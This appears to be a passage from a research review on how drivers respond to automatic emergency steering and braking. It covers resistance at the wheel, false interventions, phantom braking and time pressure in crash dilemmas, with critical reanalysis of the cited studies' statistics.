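Rosbach and colleagues found that the link between agreeing with advice and accepting it was somewhat weaker under time pressure. They had expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to accept advice that agrees with one's own opinion. They suggest that hurried experts may show automation bias, accepting advice whether or not it matches their own view. This would fit the idea that people need time to compare a suggestion with their own judgement.

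The pathologists had an advantage over the participants in the driving experiment because they could examine the image and form their own opinion. But ten seconds is a long time in a driving emergency, and nobody was in danger of crashing.

### From a key to a steering wheel

A key press is probably some evidence of which option a hurried driver would prefer, but little evidence of what she would physically do. Participants could choose either option with one finger, whereas in a car that is already braking or swerving, accepting the manoeuvre requires no action and rejecting it takes time and effort. With a half-second deadline, a driver who needs 0.2 s to move her foot to the brake has at most 0.3 s to decide. Real deadlines should therefore reduce deliberate overrides more than the experiment suggests.

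The frozen picture also removed much of what makes an emergency frightening. Nothing moved, so the other car did not grow larger, and no crash followed a wrong answer. The researchers expect time pressure to affect people more in real cars, where movement and anxiety add to the load on the driver. They did not measure how threatened participants felt, and the ratings from Study 1 came from a separate questionnaire.

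Freezing the picture helped test the claim because it separated the time available from whether the collision could be avoided. Participants could prevent the collision by choosing to avoid it, whether they had 0.5 s or 2.5 s. But the collision was avoidable in every condition, so the experiment cannot show whether people stop resisting when nothing can prevent the crash.

It also could not detect reflexive interference, because participants had no wheel to grip when startled and the car exerted no force they could resist. In a real car, a driver with half a second to respond might be ready to accept the car's suggestion and still stiffen her arms when the wheel began to turn.

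## The car steers at the last moment before a crash

When a car swerves by itself shortly before an impact, the steering wheel turns in the driver's hands. German researchers tested this in simulators and on test tracks in studies published between 2013 and 2015, mostly with drivers who did not expect the car to steer. Many of the drivers resisted a manoeuvre that would have prevented the crash.

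### Three drives towards a collision

*Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention* (Fricke, Griesche and colleagues, 2015) reports a simulator study of 40 people, who each drove three times. In the first drive, they faced a collision that the researchers call inevitable, and the car steered without any explanation beforehand. About half of the drivers braked, and most held the wheel tightly or steered against the car. *Einfluss der haptischen Rückmeldung am Lenkrad auf das Fahrerverhalten* (Schneider, 2017), a dissertation on how forces at the wheel affect drivers, puts the share who held tightly or counter-steered at 90%, or 36 people.

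Very few participants realised the car had steered. This is strong evidence against deliberate override, because drivers cannot choose to reject a manoeuvre they have not noticed. However, the evidence relies on what people remembered after a shock, and some may have felt the wheel move and then forgotten it.

Before the second drive, the researchers told participants to hold the wheel loosely. The share who gripped it tightly or counter-steered fell, but 45% still did so despite the instruction. As Schneider points out, the drivers had also experienced the situation once by then, so the instruction may not explain the whole drop.

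In the third drive, the car steered when there was no hazard, so opposing it was the right response. Drivers needed about 750 ms on average to bring the car back under control. They had already experienced two swerves, so an unprepared driver might take longer.

Fricke and colleagues liken drivers' first reaction to an automatic steering reflex. They suggest telling drivers about the swerve shortly before it happens, though an emergency leaves little time to do so.

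### A collision that braking could not prevent

The abstract of the 2015 paper does not define "inevitable", but three earlier experiments at the German Aerospace Center suggest a likely meaning. *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance* (Hesse, Schieben and colleagues, 2013), which shares three authors with the 2015 paper, summarises them. In those experiments, drivers could no longer avoid the collision by braking, but steering would still work. If the 2015 design was similar, the collision was inevitable only for a driver who braked and did not steer. However, the 2015 paper describes a collision *mitigation* system, so its swerve may only have made the crash less severe.

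In the first of the three experiments, 40 people drove along a simulated country road at 100 km/h. A vehicle suddenly appeared in their lane at a time to collision (TTC) of 2.1 s, and for 30 of the drivers the car began to swerve left at 1.4 s. Assuming that the vehicle was stationary and that hard braking means 8 m/s², the distances work out as follows:

| | Vehicle appears | Car starts to swerve |
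|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 2.1 s | 1.4 s |
| Distance left | 58 m | 39 m |
| Distance needed to stop | 48 m | 48 m |
| Latest start for braking | 0.4 s | already too late |
| Latest start for a 1.85 m sidestep | 1.2 s | 0.5 s |

A driver would have had to brake within 0.4 s of seeing the vehicle, which is too fast for someone taken by surprise. Drivers had about 1.2 s to start steering, so they could in principle have avoided the crash themselves. But all ten drivers without assistance crashed, after moving only 0.19 m sideways on average.

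The system turned the wheel with a torque of up to 9.9 Nm. On a wheel with a 19 cm radius, that is about 52 N at the rim, similar to the weight of a 5 kg bag. Hesse and colleagues chose a strong torque because drivers in the same European research project had often held the wheel or steered against the automatic steering, which reduced its effect. Some drivers also received a warning 0.7 s before the swerve, either two short tugs of the wheel to the left or a beep. In a second drive, the car swerved for no reason while there was oncoming traffic.

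| Group of ten drivers | Crashed into the vehicle | Average sideways shift at the vehicle | Left the lane in the false intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 10 | 0.19 m | not tested |
| Swerve only | 7 | 1.52 m | 7 |
| Tugs, then swerve | 5 | 1.83 m | 4 |
| Beep, then swerve | 6 | 1.52 m | 9 |

The researchers designed the swerve to avoid the vehicle completely, and they attribute its failures to drivers who held the wheel tightly or counter-steered. The 18 crashes among 30 drivers are therefore a rough measure of how often resistance made the swerve fail. The share of drivers who resisted was probably higher, since a driver could resist briefly and still miss the vehicle.

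The warnings did not clearly help. The sideways shift did not differ significantly between the three groups with assistance. Hesse and colleagues report that drivers who heard the beep crashed significantly less often than drivers without assistance, but the difference, six crashes compared with ten, is significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-tailed test.

A stronger torque is not a simple solution. The torque was too weak to prevent 18 of 30 crashes, but in the false intervention, when there was nothing to avoid, it pushed 20 of the same 30 drivers out of their lane.

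### Disconnecting the wheel from the tyres

The second experiment took place on a test track in a VW Passat converted to steer-by-wire. In such a car, sensors measure the angle of the steering wheel and motors turn the tyres, so a computer can steer regardless of how the driver turns the wheel. *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance* (Heesen, Dziennus and colleagues, 2014) appears to describe the same experiment, so its 45 drivers should be counted only once.

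The drivers thought they were testing the steer-by-wire system. While they were driving at 50 km/h, an obstacle moved into their path and covered half of the lane. In two of the three groups, the car swerved when the time to collision was 1.6 s. In one of these groups, the steering wheel stayed connected and the drivers felt a torque at the wheel. In the other, turning the wheel had no effect for 0.5 s. During the next 0.3 s, these drivers could regain control by counter-steering, and after that control returned to them automatically.

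All 15 drivers without assistance crashed, as did all 15 who remained connected, but only one of the 15 disconnected drivers did. For connected drivers, the car moved 0.45 m sideways on average, hardly more than the 0.36 m without assistance. According to Hesse and colleagues, the drivers in both of these groups braked and did not steer. The connected drivers therefore seem to have stopped the swerve mainly by holding the wheel still while they braked. They overrode the system, but this does not show that they had judged the swerve to be wrong.

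The collision was less strictly inevitable here than in the simulator. At 50 km/h, a car covers 22 m in 1.6 s and can stop in about 12 m if it brakes hard. The researchers write that the driver could not have prevented the crash by braking alone, but the car probably could have if it had braked immediately instead of only steering.

In the false intervention, at 30 km/h, all the connected drivers kept the car in its lane, with an average shift of only 0.17 m. None of the disconnected drivers did, and their cars shifted 1.82 m on average. Holding on to the wheel prevented 15 lane departures in this test, though it had allowed 15 crashes when the intervention was needed.

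In the third experiment, the researchers returned to the simulator with 57 drivers and tried to let them override the car sooner. The car again disconnected the wheel, but it returned control as soon as the driver turned the wheel more than 22° against the swerve. All 15 drivers without assistance crashed, compared with 5 of the 42 who had it. In the false intervention, every driver counter-steered past 22°, but this took 0.67 to 0.71 s on average, which was too late to stay in the lane.

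The car moved about 3 m sideways when the swerve was justified and less than 2 m when it was not. Hesse and colleagues conclude that drivers check whether a manoeuvre is justified rather than following it blindly. This seems plausible, but the check took about 0.7 s, which is half the time drivers in the first experiment had between the start of the swerve and the impact.

### What happens in the first 600 milliseconds

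Purucker, Neukum and Schneider (2015), in *Comparison of Steering Interventions in Time-critical Scenarios*, looked more closely at what drivers do during the swerve. People drove through city traffic in a moving simulator, and obstacles such as a cyclist or a car leaving a parking space occasionally entered their path. The car then applied torque to the steering wheel to turn away from the obstacle. Every version of this intervention reduced the number of collisions. Stronger or more sudden torque did not prevent more of them, and stronger and longer torque made the car overshoot more often.

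Between 200 and 600 ms, drivers slowed the movement of the wheel. This is very early for a judgement, since drivers need about 1 s to brake even in urgent situations.

Schneider explains the damping with two control processes that run at different speeds. The fast one uses the feel of the wheel to keep it where the driver wants it, and the slower one uses vision to set that position. When the wheel suddenly turns, the fast process corrects the movement as it would a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The correction continues until the driver has looked at the situation and adopted a new goal. Schneider tested this account in seven experiments and concludes that they support the role of the fast process. He also co-wrote the damping study, so the two sources are not independent.

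Schneider also summarises work by Bräuchle and colleagues (2013), who developed an algorithm to tell from a driver's steering whether an automatic swerve was a mistake. It could not detect a mistake until 0.5 s after the swerve began, and it needed 0.7 s to classify it. Drivers therefore seem to respond to justified and false swerves in much the same way at first. The 0.7 s also fits the time drivers needed to counter-steer or regain control in the false interventions.

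A short period of resistance is enough to ruin a late manoeuvre. Suppose that the driver in the first simulator experiment holds the wheel straight for 0.6 s after the swerve begins and then lets the car steer. Only 0.8 s remain before impact. At a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², the car moves

½ × 5 × 0.8² = 1.6 m

when it needs 1.85 m. A driver who changes her mind after 0.6 s still crashes. This is probably why ignoring the wheel for half a second made such a difference on the test track.

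The reaction may not be a reflex in the strict sense. Neukum and colleagues (2010), whose experiments Schneider also reviews, found that drivers moved the wheel more slowly when they only had to hold it straight than when they had to keep the car on course. A simple reflex should not depend on the task, so the early resistance is more likely a fast, practised correction. It still counts as reflexive interference if it comes before the driver has judged the situation.

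Some drivers, however, may have already decided how to respond to the obstacle, though not to the car's swerve. In the first simulator experiment, the obstacle, a vehicle, appeared 0.7 s before the steering wheel moved. If drivers there also resisted between 200 and 600 ms after the swerve began, they had already had 0.9 to 1.3 s to react to the vehicle. Many could have decided in that time to brake and stay in their lane, which includes holding the wheel straight.

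There is also a mechanical explanation. In a German test-track study of steering prompts, Sieber, Schneider and colleagues (2015) note that braking throws the driver forward, so she may brace herself against the wheel.

In the false interventions on the test track, drivers usually steered more than 22° against the car within the first half-second, but they stayed below 22° when the swerve was justified. This difference does not fit a completely blind reaction and could mean that drivers recognised the mistake very early. But the false interventions took place at a lower speed, at which the same sidestep needs a larger turn of the wheel, so the lower speed may also explain the larger correction.

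### Distracted drivers and blocked lanes

Drivers who are looking away cannot have planned to brake for an obstacle, so their first reactions should be easier to interpret. *Automatic Emergency Steering with Distracted Drivers* (2015) compared three kinds of automatic swerve with unassisted driving. Sieber and colleagues describe what appears to be the same set-up. While travelling at 50 km/h, drivers had to read aloud small signs on the left side of the road, which meant turning their gaze up to 90° away from the road. A foam dummy of a parked car then rolled into their lane from the right when the time to collision was 1.2 s.

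Schneider reports that nobody hit the dummy, even without assistance. The car had to move only 0.6 m sideways, which takes about 0.5 s at 5 m/s², so drivers could start steering as late as 0.7 s after the dummy appeared. Both the driver and the car could avoid the collision. Adding a warning tone to the torque, with or without braking the wheels on one side, seemed to help drivers reach a safe position sooner and reach the system's target sideways distance. These results cover only the car's movement, not how many drivers gripped the wheel or pulled against it.

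In a study of steering prompts, Sieber and colleagues gave 60 attentive drivers a similar emergency. For some of them, the steering wheel pulled left with about 3 Nm for 0.6 s while the car braked gently, but they had to complete the swerve themselves. Of the 24 drivers who received the pull in their first emergency, 13 did not consciously notice it. This supports the finding that few drivers in the 2015 simulator experiment knew that the car had steered, although a short pull is easier to miss than a full swerve.

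This study also measured perceived threat. In the first emergency, 60% of the attentive drivers and 82% of those looking away rated the situation as dangerous or uncontrollable. The prompts did not make the situation feel less dangerous. When the car gave a prompt for no reason, only 4 of 54 ratings were in the dangerous range. Sieber and colleagues do not report whether the drivers who felt most threatened also resisted most, so it is not possible to tell from the ratings whether threat changes the effect of time.

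Each driver faced the dummy once with the oncoming lane free and once with foam blocks in it that looked solid. Drivers moved significantly less far to the left when the lane was blocked (F(1, 50) = 36.4, p < 0.001), and none hit the blocks. Drivers have reacted similarly to automatic swerves in a real car, letting the car move further if there was room and suppressing the manoeuvre if there was not.

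These drivers were clearly using what they saw, even with only 1.2 s before a collision. But this does not rule out an early reflex, because the sideways distance reflects the whole manoeuvre, including the part after the driver has had time to look. The blocks were also visible during the approach, so drivers could have known before the emergency that they had little room on the left.

### More resistance, but of a different kind

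| Experiment | TTC when the car steered | Who could avoid the collision | Measure of threat | Drivers who opposed the swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fricke and colleagues, first drive | Not given in the abstract | Probably the car, by steering | None in the abstract | 90% |
| Hesse and colleagues, first simulator experiment | 1.4 s | Driver and car, by steering | None reported | About 60%, judging by crashes |
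| Hesse and colleagues, test track, connected drivers | 1.6 s | Car; driver only by steering | None reported | 100%, judging by crashes |
| *Automatic Emergency Steering with Distracted Drivers* | 1.2 s | Driver and car | Danger ratings in the related study | Not reported |

These rates are much higher than the 6% in the cardboard-box study and mostly higher than the 46 to 63% on the simulated motorway when the lane to the left was free. But besides having less time, these drivers were also already steering when the car intervened, whereas the drivers in the earlier studies were sitting in a car that drove itself, often with their hands off the wheel. The 6% also leaves out drivers who only gripped the wheel.

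Drivers also resisted in a different way. On the motorway, they took several seconds to reject the car's plan, and many could explain why they preferred to overtake. In the last second and a half before a crash, most drivers opposed a swerve they had not noticed, mainly by keeping the wheel where it was. Deliberate overrides were probably rare, since even drivers who had experienced the system before needed about 0.7 s to respond effectively to a mistake. Because most of these drivers were not deliberately rejecting the swerve, their resistance is compatible with the finding that people follow spoken advice more often when they are in a hurry.

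None of these experiments shows what drivers do when a collision is inevitable, because steering could prevent it in every experiment whose design is known. To test this, researchers would have to block the lane so completely that even the car could not avoid the collision. If drivers grip the wheel purely by reflex, they should then grip it as hard as they do with a free lane at the same TTC.

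## Overpowering the wheel or the brakes when the car is right and when it is wrong

When drivers on the German test track resisted the car's steering, they ruined correct swerves but also stayed in their lane when the car swerved for no reason. So a low override rate is not good in itself.

Suppose a car intervenes 100 times and is wrong in 10 of them. Drivers who override only the 10 mistakes have an override rate of 10%, and so do drivers who override 10 correct interventions and none of the mistakes. Drivers who never override have a rate of 0% and leave every mistake uncorrected.

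### A loose wheel and a stiff one

Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, tested how the strength of the automatic steering affects both kinds of intervention. Their 48 participants, aged 20 to 30, drove in a simulator with a fixed base. The researchers varied the automation's impedance, which is how strongly it holds its course against the driver's force. A motor pushed the wheel towards the angle the automation wanted:

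torque = gain × (wanted angle − actual angle)

The gain was 5.96 Nm per radian with low impedance and 18.46 with high impedance. If the automation's target is 30° (0.52 radians) from straight, a driver who keeps the wheel straight has to resist 3.1 Nm with low impedance and 9.7 Nm with high impedance. The higher torque is close to the 9.9 Nm maximum in the first simulator experiment by Hesse and colleagues.

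The researchers divided participants into three groups of 16. One group had a loose wheel (low impedance) and another a stiff one (high impedance). For the third group, the car disconnected the wheel while steering. These drivers felt the weaker torque, but turning the wheel had no effect.

The car travelled at a constant 60 km/h, and neither the driver nor the automation could brake. Occasionally, a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle entered the lane from the right and stopped in the middle. The car then swerved left when it was 17 m, or about 1 s, from the obstacle. Participants practised with two obstacles and then met eight more, and the automation steered correctly each time. The researchers had told them it would always help and advised them to keep their hands on the wheel.

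In the last drive, the automation failed. For half of each group, it did nothing when an obstacle appeared. For the other half, it swerved into oncoming traffic although the lane ahead was clear. These were the collisions:

| Group | Car swerved correctly | Car did nothing | Car swerved with no obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose wheel | 29 of 128 (23%) | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Stiff wheel | 6 of 128 (5%) | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
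| Disconnected wheel | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The equation shows why the stiff wheel helped when the car was right and hurt when it was wrong. Suppose the automation is steering to 30° and a startled driver pushes back with 3 Nm. Allowing for the simulated tyres, which pull the wheel towards the centre with 1.98 Nm per radian, the loose wheel settles at about 1°, which almost cancels the manoeuvre, while the stiff one settles at about 19°, which is still most of the turn. The driver needs that turn if there is an obstacle ahead, but it takes her into oncoming traffic if the lane is clear.

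Drivers with the stiff wheel said they had recognised the false swerve but found it hard to override in time. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that surprise made this worse. A driver who sees an obstacle is already watching whether the car will act, but a swerve on a clear road catches her unprepared, so she responds later and then needs more strength. In Fricke and colleagues' false-intervention drive, drivers took about 750 ms to regain control.

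The stiff wheel also had a drawback when the car was right to swerve. A few cars ran past the edge of the road, perhaps because drivers resisted the wheel at first and let go once they saw the obstacle.

### What the collisions do and don't measure

Bhardwaj and colleagues counted collisions, not overrides, and some of the 29 collisions with the loose wheel may have had little to do with drivers' resistance. With nobody holding it, the loose wheel reaches only about 23° of the intended 30° by the same equation, because the tyres pull it back, while the stiff wheel reaches 27°. The automation commands a larger angle as the car falls behind its planned path, but it has only a second to catch up. Part of the stiff wheel's advantage may therefore come from a stronger motor rather than from overpowering the driver.

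Each person contributed eight correct swerves, but the analysis seems to treat all 384 as independent, so a few people could account for many of the collisions. For the false swerves, the researchers report a significant difference between the loose and stiff wheels (p = 0.035), but Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p ≈ 0.12 with eight people in each group. All eight drivers with the disconnected wheel collided because the design gave them no way to avoid it.

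When the automation did nothing, the wheel should have behaved the same way for everyone, so any difference between the groups came from habit or chance. The difference was not significant (p = 0.147), although drivers in the disconnected group said they had relied on the automation and reacted late or not at all. Half of the 24 drivers avoided the obstacle by themselves, so the driver as well as the car could prevent the collision, at least when the driver had already met ten such obstacles. The researchers did not measure perceived threat. Toyota Research Institute partly funded the study and employed one of the researchers.

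Letting the driver and the car steer together can still be better than no assistance. According to *Buzz Buzz* (2026), Mulder and Abbink (2011) found that drivers with 1.4 s to avoid an obstacle hit it in 15.2% of cases with shared steering and 21.2% without it.

### How often the car can afford to be wrong

Whether a stiff wheel is safer depends on how often the car swerves by mistake. In the experiment, the stiff wheel lowered the collision rate by 18 percentage points in correct swerves and raised it by 50 points in false ones. If q is the share of swerves that are false, the two effects balance when

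0.18 × (1 − q) = 0.50 × q

which gives q ≈ 0.26. By this estimate, the stiff wheel causes fewer collisions overall as long as fewer than about one swerve in four is false.

The estimate is very rough because the 50-point difference comes from only 16 people. A true difference of 20 points would put the limit at 47%, and one of 80 points would put it at 18%. The calculation also treats every collision as equally bad, although hitting an oncoming car is usually worse than hitting a deer. These drivers had also learned that the car was always right, and they would probably have held the wheel differently if a quarter of its swerves had been mistakes.

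Data on warnings cannot be used to estimate q. The unnecessary alarms that Kaß studied were responses to real obstacles, and designers can let a warning trigger more readily than an automatic swerve.

Designers can reduce false interventions by making the system less sensitive, but it then misses more real hazards. Boigon (2024) reports in *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives* that carmakers expect a new American standard to push them towards more sensitive systems with more false interventions, though they have an interest in looser requirements. Gong and Wang (2026) warn in *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations* that false interventions can also make city buses brake harshly and reduce acceptance of the system.

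A system can also give way far more easily than the loose wheel did. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, the 2026 study with the motorcycle, compared shared steering with a design that yielded completely when the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 Nm. That is about 1 N at the rim of a wheel with a 19 cm radius, roughly the weight of an apple. The automation resumed steering only after the torque stayed below this limit for more than a second.

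This suited an experiment in which the car was always on course for a collision. But if the car were swerving correctly one second before impact, a driver who merely stiffened her arms would switch the assistance off for the rest of the emergency.

### Braking for a car that is not in the way

A driver who wants to cancel automatic braking may need to accelerate while a collision warning is sounding, which feels wrong. Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, tested this with 32 people aged 24 to 46 in a moving simulator built from a VW Golf.

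The car drove itself along a country road at SAE Level 2, with a target speed of 100 km/h. A vehicle ahead moved into a separate lane to turn left. The automation misidentified it as an obstacle in the car's own lane, gave a visual and audible collision warning and braked. Drivers had passed a truck earlier and could see it following in the mirror, so they had reason to fear a collision from behind. They could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator.

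Paula and colleagues based the deceleration on the legal minimum of 5 m/s². From 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), a car braking at this rate takes 5.6 s and 77 m to stop. The driver had less than 5.6 s to act if the truck was close. She could avoid a collision by accelerating, though the danger would not have arisen if the car had not braked.

Sixteen of the participants had experience with driver assistance systems. Before the drive, they read a sheet, based on VW and Tesla manuals, that explained how to override faulty braking. The other 16 had no such experience and did not read the sheet.

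| What the driver did before the car stopped | Experienced, with sheet | Inexperienced, without sheet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed the accelerator | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Put a foot on the accelerator but did not press it | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Pressed the brake | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Did not move the foot | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Seven drivers (22%) overrode the braking and 25 did not. Fewer of the informed drivers did so, but the difference was not significant. Because only experienced drivers received the sheet, the experiment cannot separate the effect of reading it from that of experience. Drivers who had used such systems without trouble may have been less inclined to intervene.

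Paula and colleagues conclude that drivers in a critical situation react by reflex instead of recalling what they have read. This may be true of some, but the 25 people may not all have tried to override the car and failed. The seven who braked were adding to what the car was doing, which is a reasonable response to a collision warning. The nine who never moved their feet may have believed the warning, trusted the car or still been looking for the obstacle.

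The seven drivers who did override were slow to do so. They first moved their foot after 0.82 s on average and took another 1.09 s to press the accelerator. By then, a car braking at 5 m/s² has slowed from 100 to about 66 km/h. Five hesitated before pressing the accelerator, in extreme cases moving their foot back and forth between the pedals.

*Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* describes a related simulator study, apparently with the same participants, in which drivers received a false warning without automatic braking. More than two-thirds took their foot off the accelerator, and only 6.2% braked. The situations in the two studies differed, but the comparison suggests that more drivers brake for a non-existent hazard if the car has already started braking.

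Paula and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no study had examined how drivers react to phantom braking. Nobody appears to have repeated their experiment in 2025 or 2026.

### After the car has cried wolf

A driver who has experienced needless braking may respond differently to the next failure. Fu, Johns and colleagues studied this with 48 people in a simulated suburb in *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020). The cars had automatic emergency braking, and the researchers describe them as SAE Level 3 but expected drivers to watch for failures. The system missed hazards, worked perfectly or gave false alarms, depending on the condition. Drivers then faced a potentially fatal failure.

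Drivers were more vigilant when the system was less sensitive, which helped them cope with the failure. They did worse when the car was more automated, whether the system tended towards misses or false alarms.

Mahr (2010) gives a possible explanation. People who get many false alarms respond to alerts more slowly or ignore them, while people whose system misses hazards rely on it less and check the road themselves. If an overcautious car's only mistakes so far have been braking too often, its driver has little reason to check the road and may assume the car will certainly brake when there is something to hit.

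False alarms could therefore make drivers more willing to cancel needless braking if they no longer believe the alerts, but slower to recognize it if they have stopped watching the road. The result from Fu and colleagues supports the idea that drivers watch less closely. It does not show whether they would be more willing to override the brakes with the accelerator, because the final failure apparently required them to act when the car had not.

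The severity of an earlier failure may matter less than its type. *Human operator-autonomous vehicle interactions with system bias and transitions of control* (Fu, 2019) found, in experiments on handing control back to the driver, that the severity of a first failure did not seem to affect how well people handled a later one. If severe failures are more frightening, this is weak evidence against a lasting effect of perceived threat, but it does not show whether fear during the emergency itself has an effect.

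Experience may matter partly because many drivers start out knowing little about these systems. *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, an evidence review on the British government's website, found that drivers had a limited understanding of the systems' capabilities and tended to overestimate them.

### Wanting to override, being allowed to and managing it in time

An override appears in the data only if the driver wants to oppose the car, the design lets her, and she completes the right movement in time. Reflexive interference doesn't require her to want to oppose the car.

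In the false swerves, drivers with the disconnected wheel could not override the swerve. Drivers with the stiff wheel were allowed to, and many said they wanted to, but only one of the eight avoided a collision. A researcher who recorded only the car's final path could mistake both groups for drivers who had accepted the swerve.

Every driver in the phantom-braking study was allowed to override, but it is unclear how many wanted to. If only the 16 who moved a foot to the accelerator wanted to cancel the braking, 7 of 16 (44%) succeeded, which would suggest that a lack of motivation as well as difficulty with the pedal kept drivers from overriding. In the questionnaire afterwards, however, 30 of the 32 said they had recognised the need to intervene. If all 30 wanted to cancel the braking, only 23% succeeded, which would suggest that nearly all of the failures were due to difficulty with the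 pedal.

The same people had no such difficulty with the steering wheel in the study's other scenario, where the automation let the car drift over the centre line in a bend with an oncoming vehicle 2.75 s away. One driver was already steering manually, and the other 31 all overrode the automation by steering back, although 29 of them had their hands on or between their knees when the drift began. They started to move their hands after 0.37 s on average and began steering 0.44 s later. All of them entered the oncoming lane, where they spent 1.91 s on average. Either the driver or a better system could have avoided the collision, and 97% of drivers rated the situation as critical or very critical.

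More drivers overrode the car when they had less time. All of them did so in the bend, where they had 2.75 s, compared with 22% during the false braking, where they had up to 5.6 s. Perceived threat could explain part of this difference, but Paula and colleagues report danger ratings only for the bend, so threat can't be compared between the two scenarios. Drivers in the bend could also see that the car was wrong, and they corrected it with a movement they had practised for years. To cancel the braking, they had to work out that the warning was false and then press the accelerator, which years of driving had taught them to release in an emergency.

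## Choosing when someone will be hit either way

In the German experiments on last-second swerves, an "inevitable" collision was usually one that steering could still prevent. In a stricter sense, a collision is inevitable when someone will get hurt whatever the driver or the car does, so an override changes only who gets hurt. This is a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most of the research uses surveys that give people plenty of time to answer, so it can separate the effect of inevitability from that of time pressure.

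### A cliff on one road, pedestrians on the other

Ju and Kim (2024), in *Willingness to take responsibility*, surveyed 500 students in Seoul. The students' average age was 23, and 29% had no driving licence. Half the students watched videos, and the other half read a description of the same situation.

In the videos, an automated car drove along a road with several forks where a wrong turn led off a cliff. A voice warned of the cliff and announced which road the car would take. In the last of three practice videos, rocks blocked most of the safe road, and the car drove off the cliff, as the voice had said it would. Participants could therefore expect the car to do what it announced, even if this was fatal.

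In the test video, the voice announced that the car would take the cliff road. Pedestrians then appeared on the safe road, the voice repeated the announcement, and the video stopped just before the fork. The questionnaire stated that the car could not stop in time from 100 km/h. Participants could leave the decision to the car and die, take over and hit the pedestrians, or take over and drive off the cliff themselves. They then imagined that the car was heading for the pedestrians instead and chose again. They had no specific time limit.

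When the car was going to sacrifice the driver, 88.2% chose to take over, compared with 59.4% when it was going to sacrifice the pedestrians. The videos and the text produced similar results. However, these figures include people who would have taken over only to follow the car's own path. Ju and Kim report that 77.4% of those who agreed with the car's path towards the cliff still wanted to take over, as did 34.3% of those who agreed with its path towards the pedestrians. The full breakdown follows from these percentages:

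| Answer | Car heading for the cliff | Car heading for the pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it to the car | 59 (12%) | 203 (41%) |
| Take over and keep to the car's path | 202 (40%) | 106 (21%) |
| Take over and change the path | 239 (48%) | 191 (38%) |

Two-thirds of the 29-point difference in overrides comes from people who would have taken over without changing who died. These people did not think the car had chosen the wrong path. For overrides that would have changed who died, the difference was only about 10 points.

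Ju and Kim attribute the results to self-preservation and a wish to avoid responsibility. Self-preservation fits the 239 people who would have turned away from the cliff, but not the 202 who would have driven off it themselves. Perhaps those 202 hoped to find a way out that the question had excluded, or disliked the idea of a machine deciding that they should die. Avoiding responsibility could explain why most people who were willing to sacrifice the pedestrians let the car do it. But people who took over and people who did not had similar views on who is responsible for such accidents.

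People who agreed with the car's choice were also less likely to take over. Among those who let it hit the pedestrians, 90% wanted automated cars always to put the driver's safety first, compared with 56% of those who took over. This resembles the motorway experiments, in which drivers mostly intervened because they disagreed with the car's plan.

The car's planned course also seems to have influenced which outcome people accepted. The pedestrians died in 48% of answers when the car was heading for the cliff and in 62% when it was heading for them. At least 70 people therefore accepted the pedestrians' deaths only when the car was already heading for them. But everyone answered the questions in the same order, which may have contributed to the shift.

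Ju and Kim suggest that cars could encourage drivers to take over by telling them their own safety is at risk. But in their survey, 54% of the people who took over from a car heading for the cliff would have steered it into the pedestrians.

The collision was avoidable, although the questionnaire described it as inevitable. Participants could see the pedestrians clearly 4 s before the video stopped, when the car still had at least 111 m to go. Hard braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped it in 48 m, so either the driver or the car could have prevented any harm by braking then.

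### Fifteen seconds to choose

*Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues, 2023) used an online survey of 406 people, run in November 2021, to test whether time pressure changes such choices. Each person saw pictures of eight dilemmas in which an automated car could continue and hit pedestrians or swerve and put its passengers at risk. The pictures showed the scene from the viewpoint of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Respondents said what the car should do, or that they had no preference. About half had 15 seconds per dilemma, and the rest had no time limit.

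People chose to swerve in 64% of answers with the time limit and 61% without it. The effect was only just statistically significant (coefficient 0.092, p = 0.047). Time pressure raised the odds of choosing to swerve by about 10% in the fitted model and about 17% in the raw counts.

Even this small effect is uncertain. The model appears to treat all 3,158 answers as independent, although each person gave up to eight. If each person's answers correlated at 0.1, the p-value would rise to about 0.13. The analysis also leaves out 90 cases in which people under time pressure did not answer in time. If they would have chosen not to swerve in all 90 cases, the difference between the groups would disappear.

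The effect also varied with the viewpoint:

| Viewpoint | Chose swerving, 15 s limit | Chose swerving, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 60% | 66% |
| Pedestrian | 66% | 62% |
| Observer | 67% | 55% |

Most of the increase came from observers, who were not in danger. People who imagined themselves in the car chose swerving slightly less often under time pressure, but the difference could be due to chance.

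Tolmeijer and colleagues attribute the overall increase to fast, intuitive thinking taking the place of slow, deliberate thinking. They think people instinctively swerve when an object is on the road, and that time pressure brings this instinct out. But 15 s is long enough to deliberate. The researchers chose it to create only slight pressure, because people in a pretest had taken 15.5 s on average. The disputed U-shaped relation between time to collision and swerving concerns times of about 2 s. The survey also offered no option to brake, which is what many drivers do first. Swerving also spared the pedestrians, so people may have chosen it for moral reasons.

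If an instinct to swerve were responsible, we would expect it to be clearest in people who imagined being in the car. The survey therefore offers little support for this explanation.

Experiments in virtual reality do not settle the matter. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews several that varied the decision time. In one with 60 people, apparently *Who Should We Choose to Sacrifice, Self or Pedestrian?* (2023), participants sacrificed themselves more often when they had 5 s to decide than when they had 30 s. In others, time pressure made people less consistent or less likely to minimise total harm. A theory of fast and slow thinking can explain any of these results unless it specifies in advance which choice is instinctive.

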